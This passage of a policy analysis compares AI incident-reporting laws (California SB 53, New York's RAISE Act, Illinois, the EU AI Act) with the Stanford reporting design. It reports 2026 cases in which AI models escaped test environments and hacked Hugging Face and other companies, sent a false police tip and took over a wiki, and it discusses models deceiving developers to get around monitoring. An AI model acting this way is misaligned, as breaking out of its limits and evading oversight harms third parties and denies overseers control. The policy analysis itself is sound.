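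The CISA figures are a bigger problem. Besides the 25 million vulnerabilities from federal monitoring, the paper cites a pilot that warned over 7,600 organizations about weaknesses in their systems and led to the mitigation of more than 3 million of them. It then treats CISA's work as evidence for "structured reporting systems".

But all of this was active surveillance. Easterly, then CISA's director, credited the monitoring program and scanning tools with finding over 15 million severe vulnerabilities in fiscal year 2023. Another official, quoted by The Record, attributed fixes to real-time visibility across 102 agencies. In the pilot, the government sent information to the organizations, the reverse of reporting. Vulnerabilities are also weaknesses that an attacker might use, not incidents that have already happened.

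RADAR is a similar case. The paper says RADAR found drug reactions faster than the FDA did alone, a comparison made by the project's own researchers. Its academics investigated cases themselves, so its success supports paying for investigators at least as much as collecting reports. The authors partly recognize this, since they call for partnerships to support active surveillance. For AI, that could mean repeatedly testing models after release. CISA can scan federal networks because the government owns them, but a regulator would need legal access or a company's cooperation to monitor a model in a private hospital.

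### Regulators and lawsuits

Wei and Heim's nine industries range from nuclear power to pesticides and include railroads, where a voluntary reporting system failed. The Federal Railroad Administration copied aviation's ASRS and even had NASA run the system, but only 23 of about 800 American railroads took part, and some of those later withdrew because they thought it ineffective. Wei and Heim doubt that AI companies would be more willing to take part, because they compete fiercely and share little about their models. Some of aviation's other voluntary programs also rely on labor unions, which barely exist in the AI industry.

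Another difficulty with the Stanford design is that it asks people to volunteer their mistakes but sends the reports to agencies that can punish them, such as the Federal Trade Commission. A safe harbor helps only if the people reporting trust it. It would be safer to send severe events to a regulator and near misses to a body with no power to fine anyone. The regulator would see less, but it would probably never have received many of the near-miss reports anyway.

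In December 2025 the Future Society, a nonprofit that works on AI governance, called for a national incident database with a split between mandatory and voluntary reporting much like Stanford's. Reports of deaths, infrastructure disruption and threats involving chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear materials would be mandatory, while reports of near misses and operational failures would be voluntary. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, objected that reporting could expose companies to lawsuits, and that if it did, the policy would be unlikely to pass. He also warned that sweeping requirements would burden companies and yield little useful information, though he was open to a narrower focus on critical incidents.

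Caroline Jeanmarie of the Future Society replied that reporting reduces the risk, according to Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support* (2025). Companies in court must show that they acted reasonably, and a company that learned from reported incidents and made improvements would have the records to prove it.

This is true for a company that fixes the problem. If the dosing company reports the first error, does nothing and then harms another patient, its report proves that it knew. Wei and Heim note that companies afraid of lawsuits may keep fewer records, which would also damage the reporting system. They cite a survey in which 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to report incidents if the reports were protected from legal discovery, in which each side in a lawsuit obtains the other's documents. A reasonable compromise is to keep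 the report out of court but allow the underlying facts to be used in lawsuits. The injured patient could still use the medical records and the tool's logs, and the company would lose less by reporting.

### Limits the authors concede

Gailmard and colleagues acknowledge four limits. The most familiar is the lack of a base rate. Ten reports about the dosing tool mean little until the agency knows how many doses the tool recommended. Developers and software companies hold those figures, so the agency would have to ask for them along with the reports.

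People must also recognize an event before they can report it. The doctor might blame a typing error, or not realize that the hospital's software used AI at all. In Healthcare Innovation's *Merging AI Risk Management Into Patient Safety Reporting*, an expert at Duke Health, which manages more than 100 algorithms, says there is still no standard way to detect when AI contributed to a safety event. A small clinic with less experience will find this even harder than Duke does.

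A new reporting system also has to fit with existing ones. Wei and Heim point to cybersecurity, where 22 federal agencies have at least 45 reporting requirements, some of which are duplicates. Gailmard and colleagues would extend existing systems where possible. The hospital could then report the wrong dose through the FDA's usual channels, with a flag for other agencies if the fault was in the underlying model.

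Finally, they concede that a narrow list could divert scarce resources from existing harms, such as bias, to speculative ones. Voluntary reports may not make up for this. In an example from Dai and colleagues, a rejected loan applicant usually can't tell whether the bank's algorithm discriminated. A pattern of discrimination appears only when someone compares many applicants, and the agency can do that only if the reports record who the applicants were.

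## Reporting laws and the incidents that tested them, July 2025 to December 2026

In July 2025 the White House published its AI Action Plan, which directed the federal government to help agencies and companies prepare for AI incidents. It recommended new standards, more attention to AI in responses to cyberattacks, and a center for sharing information about AI security threats across critical infrastructure. That October Gailmard and colleagues called these measures a "positive first step" but said they did not go as far as adverse event reporting. They wanted the plan to add hybrid reporting of critical events, partnerships that actively look for problems, and open access to anonymized data.

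### What the laws require

When the plan came out, only China and the European Union had adopted mandatory incident reporting for general-purpose AI, according to Wei and Heim. California followed in September 2025, when Governor Newsom signed SB 53. He had vetoed an earlier AI safety bill and then convened the group that wrote the California Report, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025). The law's text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), credits the group with "sound principles" and cites its report. Ho advised on that report, so his group has a documented but indirect link to the law, which doesn't mention the Stanford papers.

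New York and Illinois then adopted essentially the same definition of a critical safety incident. It covers four kinds of event:

- someone steals, alters or gains access to a frontier model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and this leads to death or injury;
- a catastrophe occurs, meaning more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident of certain kinds, such as an unsupervised cyberattack by a model;
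- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

The EU AI Act has two separate duties to report serious incidents. One covers high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, and the other covers general-purpose models with "systemic risk", roughly the most capable ones. The Act's definition of a serious incident covers death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental-rights law, and serious harm to property or the environment (quoted in Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026, *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*).

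The duty for high-risk systems isn't in force yet. An amendment postponed the high-risk rules to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU, high-risk systems | EU, systemic-risk models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who must report | Frontier developers | Frontier developers | Frontier developers | Providers and deployers | Providers |
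| What event | Critical safety incident | Same as California | Essentially the same | Serious incident | Serious incident |
| Deadline | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours | 72 hours | 2, 10 or 15 days, depending on the harm | "Without undue delay" |
| Public access | Anonymized yearly summary from 2027 | Yearly report on AI safety | Not confirmed | No duty to publish | No duty to publish |
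| Protection for reporters | Whistleblower rules for safety staff; reports exempt from records requests | No private lawsuits under the act | Not confirmed | EU whistleblower rules | EU whistleblower rules; a report is not an admission of wrongdoing |
| Applies from | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027 | December 2027 or August 2028 | August 2025 |
| Follows the Stanford design | Severe events first; public may also report | Same, and the regulator can make rules | Severe events first | Severe events first | Severe events first; duty on developers |
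| Departs from it | No safe harbor or open data | No open database | Much narrower list of events | Duty extends to deployers; no open data | No open data |

All five sets of rules cover only severe events, as the Stanford proposals recommended, but the states' list of events is far narrower than the Stanford list. The methotrexate overdose wouldn't count in any of the three states, because putting one patient in intensive care falls short of a catastrophe and the tool gave a wrong answer rather than escaping control. The overdose probably would count under EU law, since it seriously harmed someone's health, but the company that built the dosing tool would have no duty to report it until the high-risk rules apply.

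California and New York both accept reports from the public, a form of hybrid reporting. California's Office of Emergency Services must review reports from developers but need not review those from the public. A report needs only the date of the event, a short description, the reasons the event qualifies, and whether it involved internal use of the model, so an agency would learn little about what went wrong. New York requires the same four items, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

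California's law lacks the safe harbor. A large developer that fails to report can be fined up to $1 million, but one that reports promptly gets no protection from penalties for whatever caused the incident. Smaller frontier developers must also report, but the fines don't apply to them. EU fines for failing to report can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance Reporting Serious AI Incidents*. However, the Commission has said that reporting an incident isn't an admission of wrongdoing, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*.

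The laws depart most from the design on public access. Researchers can search millions of individual drug reports in the FDA's database, whereas California will publish only aggregated information. EU reports go to different authorities, and nobody has a mandate to combine or publish them (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026, *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*). New York may be somewhat more open, since the New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* lists wider access to incident reports among the law's improvements on California's.

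California's law also provides for less continuous evaluation than it first appears. Each year the state's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions of a frontier model and a frontier developer. This requirement doesn't cover the definition of a critical safety incident, which determines which incidents are reported to the state. New York gave a new office in its Department of Financial Services the power to make rules, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). That approach is closer to the Stanford proposals.

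### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of two models when they escaped the test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face disclosed the breach on July 16, and OpenAI said five days later that its models were responsible.

California officials said that the breach fell below the state's threshold for mandatory reporting, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 GovAI brief by Zaheed Kara. Arnold and Llerena (2026) had already suggested why, based on the statute, in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*. Nobody was hurt and the damage was limited, which rules out the three kinds of event that require actual harm and leaves only the kind that involves deception.

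The models got around OpenAI's restrictions, but it wasn't clear that they had tried to hide this. The test was designed to measure hacking skill, and as far as Arnold and Llerena knew, OpenAI hadn't planned for an attack on a real company, so the exception for tests probably didn't apply. The hardest condition to meet was a materially higher risk of catastrophe. One could argue that the models showed this by breaking out and attacking an unrelated company, but the link to mass deaths or a billion dollars of damage is weak.

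Arnold and Llerena object that a company must answer all these questions before it knows whether to report, when the purpose of a report is to help answer them. This seems right. A reporting duty that depends on whether a model was being deceptive also gives a company an incentive not to investigate closely.

OpenAI reported the breach to the EU's AI Office. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky*, say that it was reportable but that future incidents may not be. Fischer and Presta (2026), in *AI Goes Off Script*, are less sure that this one was, since it caused none of the harms in the Act's definition of a serious incident. The best argument for a duty to report is the Commission's guidance, which says that serious incidents include cybersecurity breaches but isn't binding.

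Another difficulty is that the duty begins only when a model goes on the market, and OpenAI said the model chiefly responsible was a research model it had never released, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. The Act also exempts research and testing before release, though not testing in real-world conditions. Lawmakers and lawyers told MLex (2026) that the escape raised questions about whether the law needs updating. The other model, GPT-5.6 Sol, seems to have been on the market already, which makes the case for reporting stronger than if OpenAI had tested only the unreleased model and caused the same damage.

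The AI Office found OpenAI's disclosure insufficient and opened an investigation. The Stanford proposals call for reports to lead to this kind of follow-up.

The Stanford RegLab and HAI proposals suggest reporting events such as security breaches and "emergent malicious behavior", even if no one is hurt. The breach fits the first category and arguably the second, but it happened during a test, and the proposals cover AI only after deployment. Read strictly, they would not have required OpenAI to report it, though Hugging Face could have done so voluntarily. The obvious remedy is to cover testing and internal use as well. California's law already does so in principle, because its definition isn't limited to released models, but its reporting threshold is a problem.

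### Incidents that came to light late

AI models also breached companies other than Hugging Face. Anthropic reported that some of its Claude models had hacked into three companies during cybersecurity tests. Google's Gemini also hacked three companies, during a test by an outside lab, and Google disclosed this nearly two months later, after *The Wall Street Journal* asked about it. Fischer and Presta wrote that, as of November 30, 2026, no such breakout had clearly met the states' definition.

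They also describe how an OpenAI agent breached the statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI told the government a month after discovering the breach, by emailing a general public inbox. It later apologized and said it should have shared its preliminary findings sooner. A 72-hour reporting deadline would have helped if the breach had qualified as a reportable incident.

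Reporting deadlines have less effect when a company doesn't know that an incident has occurred. In July an Anthropic model under test sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police. Hoefer (2026) writes in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* that Anthropic detected the tip in late September and told the police in early October. Most of the delay came before detection, and California's 15-day deadline would not have shortened that part because it runs from discovery. New York's deadline runs from a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred, which might come a little earlier, but someone would still have to notice something first.

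Researchers unaffiliated with OpenAI discovered that its agents had taken over a German wiki, which neither the company nor the AI Office had noticed. OpenAI then filed an EU incident report. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. Outsiders therefore need a way to report incidents, and it makes little sense for California to treat reviewing their reports as optional.

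### The federal response, October 2026

According to *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* (Merken and Scarcella, 2026), federal law in September still imposed no general duty to disclose dangerous model behavior that hadn't yet caused concrete harm. Public companies had four business days to disclose a cyber incident once they judged it material to investors, and state laws covered leaks of personal data. A company that found alarming behavior in testing might not have to report it to anyone. A bill in Congress would have required companies to report attempts to evade human oversight, but it hadn't passed.

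The next month Anthropic disclosed that a model had filed 20 incomplete visa applications on a live State Department website. Anthropic had told the model to fill in a practice form, but the form failed to load. The department processed none of the applications. The White House's new task force, the Super Intelligence Force, then said that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models and quickly remedy any harm. Days later it put Emil Michael, an under secretary of war, in charge of designing a process for reporting breaches, hacks and other incidents to federal officials.

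It isn't clear what would happen to a company that ignored the demand. At the end of November, Fischer and Presta still found no federal law that clearly required companies to report breakouts.

The day after Michael's appointment, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA published voluntary practices for incidents during the training and evaluation of advanced AI agents. The practices define a "control incident" as one in which an agent, without being instructed to, takes significant actions that compromise the limits or oversight its operator has set. An incident counts even if it affects nobody outside the company. An attack in which an outsider tricks the model into misbehaving doesn't count, because the agent isn't the primary cause.

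The Hugging Face breach seems to fit this definition easily, and nobody would need to decide whether the models were being deceptive. The practices also define near misses and set up channels for sharing both kinds of event with the three agencies. They say companies should preserve evidence, keep logs that are hard to tamper with, look for root causes and strengthen their controls before restarting a system. These provisions are much more informative than California's four items.

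The October federal practices cover incidents during testing, such as an agent breaking out of a test, which the Stanford design leaves out. They don't cover the incidents that the design was written for, such as a wrong dose in a hospital. The practices are also voluntary, and the railroads' failed copy of aviation's reporting system shows that voluntary reporting can achieve little when companies see no benefit. California could give the practices some legal force, because SB 53 lets the state accept compliance with a federal law or guidance document in place of its own reporting rules if the federal reporting standards are at least as strict. A developer that chose this route would break state law if it then failed to meet the federal standard. It is unclear whether the October practices would qualify, since California's law sets firm deadlines and a voluntary document may not.

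### Missing investigations and missing companies

GovAI, a think tank, accepts the case for reporting but argues that too little can be learned from reports alone. OpenAI let METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, investigate the Hugging Face breach. GovAI says limited, voluntary investigations like this one produced useful lessons but left important questions unanswered. Neither the states nor the EU requires an independent investigation, and the EU doesn't require developers to routinely share lessons with competitors.

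Kara recommends making independent investigations mandatory for sufficiently serious incidents and near misses. Developers would have to preserve specified data, plan how to fix failures and show that they had done so. He would also extend mandatory reporting to near misses and to training, evaluation and internal use, make it easier to trace an agent to its operator, and test safe harbors. The safe harbor comes from the same tradition as the Stanford design, but Gailmard and colleagues would keep near-miss reports voluntary, at least at first.

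Arnold and Llerena partly answer the worry about burden. They argue that a short report takes so little work that the law can require one for many more events, while saving detailed disclosures for the worst. Like Wei and Heim, they would allow reports in phases. They would also give agencies the power to investigate, since officials often won't know what to ask until something has happened. Within a month, the October practices included several of GovAI's points, including those on near misses and evidence, but the company could decide whether to follow them.

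Hoefer raises the old problem of lawsuits. Mandatory investigations would make it worse unless there were limits on how courts could use the findings.

In *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, Matias and Zhang (2026) object instead that New York's law covers too few companies. A law based on the computing power used to train a model does little to address agents, whose risk depends on their autonomy, their tools and where people use them. In June 2026, researchers at the University of Toronto showed that publicly available models running on local machines could power a computer worm that adapts as it spreads. When people run an open model on their own machines, its developer may never see what goes wrong. Matias and Zhang want reporting to cover everyone in the chain from developer to user. They also want a cheaper way to file reports.

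California's legislators acknowledged in SB 53 that models from smaller companies may become dangerous and that further laws may then be needed. In the meantime, the law encourages but doesn't require reports about less advanced models. The stated reason is to avoid burdening small companies. That is a sensible reason not to require a long safety plan, but a much weaker one for not requiring a one-paragraph notice that someone has died.

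The criticism also applies to the Stanford design, which puts the duty on core developers and relies on voluntary reports for the rest. The EU's high-risk rules are better here because they also give deployers duties. If those rules work, they will help show whether hospitals and employers can recognize an AI incident, but there will be no evidence before about 2028 because the rules were postponed.

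### What the recorded incidents show

Mumtaz, Noor and Mumtaz (2026), in *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance*, tried to measure how often incident reports show companies meeting the duties in such rules. They started with 1,365 records in the AI Incident Database and kept the 480 from 2020 to 2026 that were relevant to governance after deployment, excluding misuse, scams and similar cases. They then ran an automated search of the reports for evidence that companies had met provisions of the EU AI Act, EU data-protection law and a voluntary NIST framework.

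In 77.1% of incidents, there was no evidence of the monitoring that the AI Act requires for high-risk systems. Among incidents the authors judged serious enough to report, 82.9% showed no evidence of a report. But companies often acted once the harm was public, and 57.5% of cases involved a recall, suspension or shutdown.

These figures can't show that companies broke the law. Many of the incidents happened before the AI Act existed, and its high-risk duties still don't apply. The database also relies heavily on news coverage, and reports to regulators are often confidential, so a company could have reported an incident without it appearing in the data. The study itself distinguishes missing evidence from a legal finding. It does show how little an outsider can learn about whether anyone reported an incident, which is a decent argument for public access.

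Its most striking result is less reliable. Companies' own monitoring caught only 24 of the 480 incidents. Of those, 87.5% fully or partly met the AI Act's monitoring requirement, compared with 5.3% of the incidents that outsiders found. But the coding used the method of detection as one sign of compliance, so an incident caught by internal monitoring was already likely to pass. The paper warns about the small sample and selection bias, but this overlap is a bigger problem.

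Mengesha and colleagues searched the same database for chatbots that had encouraged, or failed to discourage, suicide or self-harm among US users. They found two matching entries for 2024 and twelve for 2025. Because one entry can cover many conversations, they estimated that the 2025 entries represented between 10,014 and 110,025 such conversations. Even an exact count wouldn't show how common these conversations are without figures on total use. California's yearly summary will need usage figures too, but SB 53 doesn't require developers to include them in their incident reports.
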